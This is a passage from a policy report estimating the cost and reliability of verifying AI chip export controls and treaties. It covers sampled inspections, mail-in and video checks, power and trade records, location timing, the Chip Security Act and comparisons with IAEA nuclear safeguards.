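|---|---|---|
| p | Detection probability | 90% |
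| H | Size of the forbidden run, in operations | 2.56 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 for an H100 |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Number of chips the owner has | 1,000 to 10 million |
| f | Records a chip saves per day, on average | 0.1 |
| Tm | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

Dividing H by a gives the work in chip-days, about 29,600 for PaLM. Doing that work in a year takes 81 H100s. If the owner has 100,000 chips, a random check has a 0.081% chance of landing on one of the 81. The term with e is the 95% chance that the chip has saved a record, which lowers the chance of finding evidence to 0.077% per check. The logarithms then give the earlier figure of about 2,980 checks. The run lasts about 12 monitoring periods of 30 days, so inspectors can make about 245 checks in each.

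The next table gives Shavit's results for training runs of different sizes. The last three are projections for future models.

| Training run | H100s needed for a year | Checks a year, 100,000 chips | Checks a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |
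| 10 trillion parameters | 412,000 | n/a | 58 |

Detecting a training run can take far more checks than detecting diversion, because an owner willing to train slowly needs very few chips. CNAS's estimate assumes inspectors are looking for 10,000 diverted chips in a pool of 10 million, while an inspector looking for a run the size of PaLM has to find one of just 82 chips. For the run that needs 4,030 chips, Shavit's estimate is close to CNAS's 5,000 checks.

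An owner gains little by slowing down a training run to avoid detection. Using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long makes inspectors less likely to find one of those chips in any given round, but it also gives them ten times as many rounds. Shavit calculates that stretching a run even a hundredfold lowers the detection probability by less than 5%.

In the estimate of 232,000 checks, about 105 chips could complete the training run in a year. Shavit gives each inspector the same workload that CNAS allows for each field office. At CNAS's figure of $300,000 per person, the 232 inspectors would cost about $70 million a year.

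The real cost would probably be higher. After reading a chip's records, inspectors would have to compare them with the owner's account of the training, partly by repeating some of the computation. Many chips already in use also lack the security features that the method needs. Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the permitted size, because records from the permitted first half don't prove a violation. Inspectors could correct for this by halving H, but that would double the number of checks.

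### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker asked whether chip inspections would be a heavier burden than the nuclear inspections that states already accept, and answered with three rough comparisons rather than a budget.

The IAEA was making about 2,900 inspections a year. Estimates of the number of large data centers ranged from 100 to 1,000, and presumably only some of those had cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could therefore have visited each site several times a year without exceeding the IAEA's total.

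Baker also compared how many items nuclear and chip inspectors would check each year. The IAEA was verifying 25,000 seals a year and, by Baker's estimate, about 140,000 other items. For chips, Baker assumed a future pool of 2.5 billion, more than 100 times today's 20 million, and a violation that needed between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. That gives 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year, at most about four times the IAEA's 140,000 items. For today's stock, the same formula gives about 460 to 4,600 checks a year.

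Inspections also reduce production. If nuclear plants lose two days a year to inspections, world output falls by about 0.002%. For AI chips, the loss would be 0.006%, even under Baker's assumptions that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day and that AI chips produced everything in the world economy.

The assumption about the world economy greatly overstates the loss, so this last result should hold even if other inputs are far off. The comparison of visits is weaker because Baker counted only large data centers, and a rule that covered sites with 100 chips could require many more visits. Baker also warns readers not to treat any of these calculations as robust predictions.

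### The CNAS program with today's chips

CNAS's pool contained only exported chips, so updating its estimate requires an estimate of how many exported chips there are now. If chips are distributed like computing power, about 72% of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are in the United States and 10% are in China. That leaves 18%, or about 3.6 million, in other countries. Some of these chips may never have needed a US license.

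With the goal still at 10,000 chips, the missing share is 10,000 out of 3.6 million, or 0.278%. Dividing ln 0.1 by ln(1 − 0.00278) gives 828 checks per draw, so two draws a year would require 1,656. Based on CNAS's cost figures, the program would cost about $11.2 million a year in 2023 prices. Avellar and Grunewald report that the Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and the program's annual cost would be 2.5% of that amount.

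However, chips are much more powerful than they were in 2023. About 2,940 of Nvidia's B300s have the computing power of 10,000 H100s. With 2,940 chips as the goal, the exported stock requires 5,638 checks a year.

Replacing the mail with site visits raises the cost much more. There seems to be no published price for inspecting a data center, but the IAEA's accounts give a rough guide. In 2022, the IAEA spent €152 million from its regular budget and €26 million in extra contributions on safeguards, and carried out 2,975 field verifications, which works out to about €60,000 per verification.

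The next table applies this price to every site that should hold a sampled chip. It assumes that chips are spread across sites as in the hypothetical distribution used earlier for reporting thresholds, and that the exported chips follow the same pattern.

| Chips in the pool | Missing chips to detect | Checks a year | Cost by mail | Visits a year | Cost of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 million exported | 10,000 | 1,656 | $11.2 million | about 530 | €32 million |
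| 3.6 million exported | 2,940 | 5,638 | $11.9 million | about 1,170 | €70 million |
| 20 million worldwide | 10,000 | 9,210 | $12.7 million | about 2,940 | €176 million |
| 20 million worldwide | 2,940 | 31,326 | $17.1 million | about 6,490 | €388 million |

The price per visit could easily be off by a factor of two. The IAEA's budget also pays for laboratory work, satellite images and more than 1,400 cameras, and its verifications averaged almost five days in the field. At the same cost per field day, a two-day visit would cost about €25,000. The worldwide program with a goal of 10,000 chips would then cost €74 million instead of €176 million.

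Inspectors could also make fewer visits by choosing sites first and then chips within them, though this would lower their chance of finding a few emptied sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. In the hypothetical distribution, 286 sites have at least 10,000 chips. Visiting each of them twice a year would cost about €34 million and cover 69% of the world's chips.

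At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips, with methods that include resident inspectors and rerunning some of the declared work. Keeping one inspector on duty day and night takes about five people. Doing this at the same 286 sites would require 1,430 inspectors and, at CNAS's staff cost, $429 million a year. This monitoring would provide evidence about how owners use their chips, which a count cannot provide.

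### Return requests, cameras and video walkthroughs

Avellar and Grunewald rate several cheaper substitutes for visits by how hard they would be to evade. The ratings are their own judgment, and nobody has tested these methods against determined smugglers.

| Method | Rated effectiveness | What it loses compared with a visit |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | |
| Request to send in a chip within 24 to 48 hours | High | Evidence of which building the chip was in, and any view of undeclared chips |
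| Fixed cameras | Medium | A hands-on check that the hardware is genuine |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | A hands-on check, and any view of what happens off camera |

A return request lets inspectors examine the chip itself, which makes a replica much easier to spot than on video. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use a large carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, which would make it harder to ship the chip from an unauthorized place. They suggest starting in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, to keep the cost down.

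The "high" rating makes sense for export controls, where the main concern is whether a chip has left the country. It would be too generous for a treaty, because a government could quickly truck a chip back from a secret domestic site. A government might also refuse to send chips to a rival's embassy. Shavit suggests a neutral inspection site, which could suit owners who don't want inspectors in their data centers.

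Fixed cameras have worked in other inspections. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to monitor nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq used remotely controlled cameras to monitor missile-engine test stands. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald recommend cameras that authenticate themselves with cryptographic certificates and are placed in view of one another, so that anyone who tampers with one is filmed by another. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so an owner would have to fake two kinds of data at once.

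These safeguards protect the footage, but they don't stop someone from putting a replica server in front of the camera.

In a walkthrough, the owner's staff carry a camera around the data center while the auditor tells them where to go. The auditor can ask them to hold up a code, open a particular server or show chips with randomly drawn serial numbers. These unpredictable requests make it harder to fake the walkthrough with a recording or an AI-generated video. But the auditor can't pick up a suspicious chip, search a side room or confirm that staff have disconnected a server from outside networks before attestation.

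Combining video checks with fewer visits would cut costs, but the video checks might add nothing against a diverter who can fool them. Suppose inspectors draw 828 exported chips, visit a random tenth of the sites and check the rest by video. If every fake passes on video, the chance of detecting 10,000 missing chips falls from 90% to about 21% when the missing chips are spread over many sites, and to 9% when they are all from one.

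A fourth substitute is the response timing described earlier. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network of servers to measure the delays. Response timing could cover every connected chip instead of a sample for about the cost of the mail-in program, but it can't locate chips in storage or in transit.

### Chips that owners can't mail one at a time

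The mail-in proposals rely on chips being small and easy to remove. CNAS expected owners to remove a chip as they would for a repair, and argued that inspections would add little to the swaps data centers already make. Avellar and Grunewald make the same argument using replacement data for A100s and H100s. Swaps of these chips, at about nine per 2,000 a year, still outnumber CNAS's single inspection.

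Removing one chip is much less practical in the newer systems that fill a rack. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the 72 chips are in 18 liquid-cooled trays of four, and they share circuit boards with the processors that control them. An owner would have to drain and ship an entire tray to send in one chip. Removing the tray could also interrupt a job running across the rest of the rack, so Baker's assumption of 100 idle chips per inspection may be about right for these systems.

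Even if shipping raised the cost of each inspection from $200 to $2,000, the program for 3.6 million exported chips would cost about $14 million a year, still less than half the cost of visits. The bigger expenses would be lost computing time and a reserve of spare trays. BIS would need several types of spare tray, since a tray from one system won't fit another, and CNAS's reserve of 100 chips would make only 25 trays.

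Each tray would give inspectors four chips to check, but if a diverter removes whole trays, four chips from one tray provide less evidence than four drawn separately. BIS would therefore still need about as many requests as before. Visits suit these racks better because inspectors can attest the chips in place, and one rack can supply dozens of them.

### Compared with the IAEA

In 2023, the IAEA's safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and €28 million in extra contributions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the department made more than 3,000 verification visits that year. The IAEA counted over 3,150 in 2024, at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations.

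The worldwide chip program with a goal of 10,000 chips would need about 2,940 visits a year, making it about as large as the IAEA's safeguards work. The version for exported chips would need 530 visits, about a sixth as many as the IAEA made in 2024 but more than half the number of end-use checks that BIS carried out in 2021 for all kinds of goods.

Most of the IAEA's safeguards staff are not inspectors. An IAEA brochure mentions a core group of over 275 inspectors, while the title of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives 350. With 275 inspectors, the safeguards department would have about two other employees for each one. At that ratio, Shavit's 232 inspectors would belong to an organization of about 700 people. CNAS's program could manage with 33 only because it would use the US government's offices and legal powers. An international inspectorate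 would have to get these from its member states.

These sums are small compared with the value of the chips. At CNAS's figure of $40,000 each, 10,000 missing chips would be worth $400 million, about twice the yearly cost of the worldwide visits meant to detect such losses. Money may be easier to find than political agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* treats data-center inspections as a long-term goal and notes that states adopted the IAEA's model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after founding the agency.

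## Combining sample results with power, trade and intelligence evidence

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a weapon, partly in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors visited regularly. The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. According to Baker, the inspection system of that time repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, although none of the states involved built a weapon before its program was discovered or abandoned.

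The IAEA then moved toward a "state-level approach". Avellar and Grunewald explain that it tailors inspections to a broad range of information about a state's nuclear capabilities. Inspectors also follow up tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer, and the political bar to visiting suspect sites is much lower in states that have signed an Additional Protocol. Baker finds no known major failure of this stronger system, but the record would not include an undiscovered program.

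Russia and several other states objected when the IAEA explained the approach to its members in the early 2010s. They argued that it left too much to the agency's judgment, could treat states with similar plants differently, and gave rival governments a way to influence inspections. A fixed rule, such as four visits a year to every plant of a certain size, avoids these objections but is easier for a cheating state to plan around.

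A sample drawn from a declared list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. Inspectors could also use power, trade and intelligence evidence, which is less precise than a serial number check but covers more places.

### Electricity and heat

A site's electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running there. Suppose a site uses 15 MW on average. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kW, or 1.25 kW per chip, but might average only 60% to 90% of that. The site also needs power for cooling and lighting. Dialogue Earth's *Can Malaysia’s AI data centres go green?* reports that very large data centers can keep their total power use to 1.1 times what the computers use. A less efficient site might need 1.4 times. The table shows how many H100s 15 MW could supply.

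| Average load on the servers | Total power 1.1 times the computers' use | Total power 1.4 times the computers' use |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18,200 chips | 14,300 chips |
| 90% | 12,100 chips | 9,500 chips |

An owner who declared 9,500 chips could therefore have another 8,700 undeclared chips without the power reading looking suspicious. Metering the servers separately and checking the owner's workload records might reduce the error to 5%, but 5% of a 100,000-chip site is still 5,000 chips.

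Inspectors also need to know the chip model. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists the H100 at 700 W and the B200 at 1,000 W. At those ratings, 7,000 B200s use as much electricity as 10,000 H100s but have nearly 60% more computing power. An owner who has sold some chips can also keep the power reading up by running older chips or electric heaters.

Malaysia's planned disclosures of chip imports and power use would provide this kind of data. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said they will also cover each site's location and operator. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to present a data-center bill to parliament in 2027, and that only chips under US export controls will have to be declared.

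That exemption would make the power figures much harder to interpret. If a site declared 5,000 controlled chips but used enough power for 10,000, the owner could say the rest were exempt. Tom's Hardware adds that chips may arrive long before anyone installs them, and that the minister did not say whether owners would have to report serial numbers or accept inspections. The disclosures could still help inspectors decide where to look. For example, a site that had imported 10,000 chips but used only 2 MW for a year would need to explain the mismatch.

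Satellite images can help with sites that have no reliable meter. The size of the cooling plant limits how much computing a site can do, and a thermal image can show whether the plant is running. But almost all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, so a thermal image is mostly a less precise power reading. At 1.5 kW per chip, a secret cluster of 10,000 chips would give off 15 MW of heat, which a state could probably disguise by putting the cluster in a steelworks or an ordinary data center. Disguising 100,000 chips would be harder. Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centers may be difficult to detect and would rather track chips through the supply chain, which passes through only a few companies.

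### Production and trade records

Inspectors can compare a state's declarations with records of how many chips it should have. If a state has imported 500,000 chips, re-exported 20,000 and scrapped 30,000, the chips' owners should together declare 450,000. A 2% error in the import figure would be 10,000 chips, enough for a large cluster.

The uncertainty is greater for a state that makes its own chips. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a standard silicon wafer, but some don't work. If a factory processed 10,000 wafers and inspectors knew only that between 60% and 70% of the chips worked, they would have to allow for 360,000 to 420,000 working chips.

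Official records may also measure something other than deliveries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US licensing records released in November showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none of those chips had shipped as of May. Malaysia introduced export controls on American AI chips in 2025 (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026), so permit records should show lawful shipments out of the country but not smuggled ones.

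Avellar and Grunewald suggest tracing a random sample of chips through every document from the manufacturer to the data center. They rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because companies can forge papers and hide their owners. The checks are more useful when the documents come from several unconnected companies, since someone diverting chips would have to corrupt all of them. Even then, a gap like the one reported at Megaspeed is only a reason to visit the data center and count its chips.

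### How far away a chip can be

Inspectors could also use the response timing described earlier. If a chip replies within one millisecond to a server at a known location (a landmark), it can be at most 150 km away. Each landmark defines a circle on the map, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses this method to disprove false location claims. In its test, 169 measuring stations responded, and one gave a physically impossible reading because its registered location was wrong. Comparing that reading with the others was enough to identify the error.

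The overlap is usually large. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research center CSET that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Johor Bahru in Malaysia is less than 20 miles from central Singapore, so the method might not show which country a chip was in. It would be better at showing that a chip was not in China. A treaty inspector would need more precision, because a state could move chips to a secret hall across town. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to the chip can make the measurement much more precise, but inspectors would have to install and protect one at every site.

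An owner can add a delay to make a chip's location more difficult to determine. Making the chip seem closer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private connections could do it, presumably by misleading a system that expects normal internet delays. Someone could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, or extract a chip's secret key and answer from anywhere.

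Chips that don't respond are also a problem. If servers are out of service 0.6% to 0.7% of the time, as at the supercomputing center described earlier, about 650 of every 100,000 chips would be unresponsive at any moment for innocent reasons.

Nvidia's own system, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about 0.5% of the world's stock. Nvidia now says it will require the software at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and make physical checks after delivery. It has not said when the requirement starts.

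### The Chip Security Act

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a safeguard of this kind. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, in a version that doesn't require companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

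The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to meet it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" visits don't have to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date of a visit can bring chips back in time for it. Commerce could fix this when it writes the detailed rules.

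The bill is not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that in early December, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott became the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the measure's chances look good. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so inspections could remain an alternative to tracking.

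### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A large diversion needs many helpers. By the earlier estimate, moving 500 chips between distant sites in 20 hours takes 40 technicians. If each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there would be a 55% chance that at least one did. In practice, the chances aren't independent, because a government that frightened one technician into silence would probably frighten the others.

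The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers and others who break export rules. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, officials would have to begin a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. That may be quick enough to punish a smuggler, but a 90-day training run could be two-thirds finished by then. Rewards paid from fines would also do little to expose cheating by a government, which is unlikely to pay the fines. People hoping for a reward, or competitors, might also file false reports.

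Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit insiders and direct satellites at a suspect building, but they can also be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States wrongly claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, relying mainly on one informant, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had lied. Inspectors had made the opposite error in Iraq twelve years earlier, when they missed a real weapons program.

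### After a clean sample

Bayes' rule shows how much each piece of evidence should change an inspector's estimate. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the owner has cheated, divided by the probability of seeing it if the owner is honest. Suppose inspectors initially put the probability that an owner has diverted chips at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. They take a sample that had a 90% chance of detecting the diversion and find nothing wrong. A cheat has a 10% chance of passing and an honest owner with an accurate list always passes, so the ratio is 0.1. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 190, or a probability of about 0.5%.

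The power reading is then lower than the declared chips should need. If 40% of cheating owners and 5% of honest ones have such a reading, the likelihood ratio is 8. The odds of cheating rise to 8 to 190, a probability of about 4%, which is close to the inspectors' starting estimate.

A thermal image also shows less heat than expected. If its likelihood ratio is also 8 and its errors are independent of the power reading's, the probability of cheating rises from 4% to 25%. But an honest owner whose chips had little work that month would have both a low power reading and a cool building. If, among owners with a low power reading, the image looks cool for 90% of those who are cheating and 80% of those who are honest, its likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the probability rises only from 4% to 4.5%. Treating the two measurements as independent would therefore make the probability of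 cheating look more than five times as high as it is.

Reassuring results can also be wrong for the same reason. The 0.5% probability of cheating after a clean sample covers only cheating that involves declared chips. If half of all cheaters would use chips they had never declared, a cheater's chance of passing the sample would be 55%, and a clean result would leave a 2.8% probability of cheating. More samples from the same list could not bring that below about 2.6%, because they would all miss undeclared chips.

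The starting estimate of the chance of diversion is a judgment, and governments will disagree about it. A rival government that started at 50% would still put the chance at 9% after the same clean sample that lowered the inspectors' estimate to 0.5%.

### After an alarm

Suppose the sample raises an alarm, under a plan that catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest owners. A cheat is 18 times as likely as an honest owner to trigger an alarm, so the odds of cheating rise from 1:19 to 18:19, a probability of about 49%. Even with a fairly accurate plan, cheating and an innocent cause are about equally likely after an alarm, because honest owners are so much more common.

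A low power reading with an independent ratio of 8 would raise the probability to 88%. But an honest owner who moved some servers to another building and forgot to update the list would have both missing chips and a low reading. If 25% of honest owners with an alarm have a low reading, instead of the usual 5%, the ratio falls from 8 to 1.6 and the probability to 60%. Inspectors should ask where the servers went and go to see them rather than argue over these numbers.

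### Random visits and suspected sites

Avellar and Grunewald would use location checks as a first line of detection and send inspectors when something looks wrong. This saves visits only if false leads are rare. If 5% of 3,000 honest sites had an unexplained power reading in a given year, inspecting them all would take 150 visits.

Suppose there are 1,000 sites, inspectors can make 60 visits a year, and outside evidence raises suspicion about 20 of the sites. One site is cheating, and a visit there would expose it. The table gives the chance that inspectors visit the cheating site in two cases.

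| Plan | Evidence has a 50% chance of pointing to the cheating site | Evidence never points to it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 sites at random | 6% | 6% |
| The 20 suspected sites, plus 40 others at random | 52% | 4% |
| The 20 suspected sites, three times each | 50% | 0% |

Following up suspicions is worthwhile here, and one visit to each suspected site is enough if the visit is thorough. The 40 random visits matter even though they seem to add little, because without them a state that learned what attracts suspicion could cheat with no risk of a visit. Random visits work much better against a state that spreads its cheating across many sites. If 30 of the unsuspected sites were involved, the 40 visits would have a 72% chance of reaching at least one.

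Random visits also show how often honest sites have low power readings or missing chips. Inspectors need these rates to calculate the likelihood ratios, and they couldn't learn them by visiting only suspected sites. A random visit also implies no accusation, unlike a "challenge inspection" under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which any member can demand at a suspect site. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years.

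An inspectorate should set aside a fixed number of random visits that it cannot use to follow up leads, however urgent they seem. Otherwise a rival could use up all its visits by submitting 60 plausible tips.

### Evidence the accused cannot see

Intelligence agencies often refuse to let an accused state see their evidence because it could reveal an informant or which messages the agencies can read. If inspectors could use only evidence they were free to share, they would lose many of their best leads to undeclared sites.

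An accused state can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. Iran complained for years that it could not get copies of documents the IAEA was asking it to explain. Secret evidence can also be false. In 2003, the IAEA examined papers that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger and concluded they were forgeries. It could do this only because a government had handed over the documents themselves.

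A reasonable compromise is to let secret intelligence guide where inspectors go, such as to a particular warehouse, but to base formal findings only on chips, records or measurements that the accused state can examine and dispute. This protects a state from being found in violation because of a rumor, although rivals could still use tips to get inspectors into a military site. The inspectorate could require a second, unrelated source before acting on a tip about a sensitive site. It would have to check where each source got its information, or it might count a single unreliable informant, such as Curveball, who fabricated claims about Iraqi biological weapons, as two sources.

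### Three inspections or seven

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious events on Soviet territory. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, down from its earlier request for 20.

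If five of 50 ambiguous events in a year were secret tests, and an inspection always identified a test, three inspections of randomly chosen events would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. By the earlier deterrence formula, the penalty would have to exceed 2.6 times the gain with three inspections, but only 0.8 times with seven.

The calculation can't determine whether 28% is enough. Daley argues that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government should accept, and inspections also gave the other side an opportunity to spy. The two sides did not agree on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

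Opponents of a full ban could also point out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how well this would work in practice, so opponents could assume it would work very well and call any ban unverifiable. Opponents of a chip agreement could likewise call it unverifiable by citing the 8,700 extra chips consistent with a power reading, without mentioning that a state would also have to buy the chips, install them and find staff to run them, all in secret.

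Daley warns that better monitoring may not settle such disputes. Power readings and chip reports could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments or how much computing power a state can mobilize. A state that fears this will share less data, so its rivals will be less certain that it is complying and will ask for more access. He wants the two sides to test jointly what each method detects and what sensitive information it reveals, before they commit to positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades on such work for nuclear tests, and a later test-ban treaty adopted many of the group's ideas. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such a long effort and suggests short rounds of testing, which each country could begin on its own.
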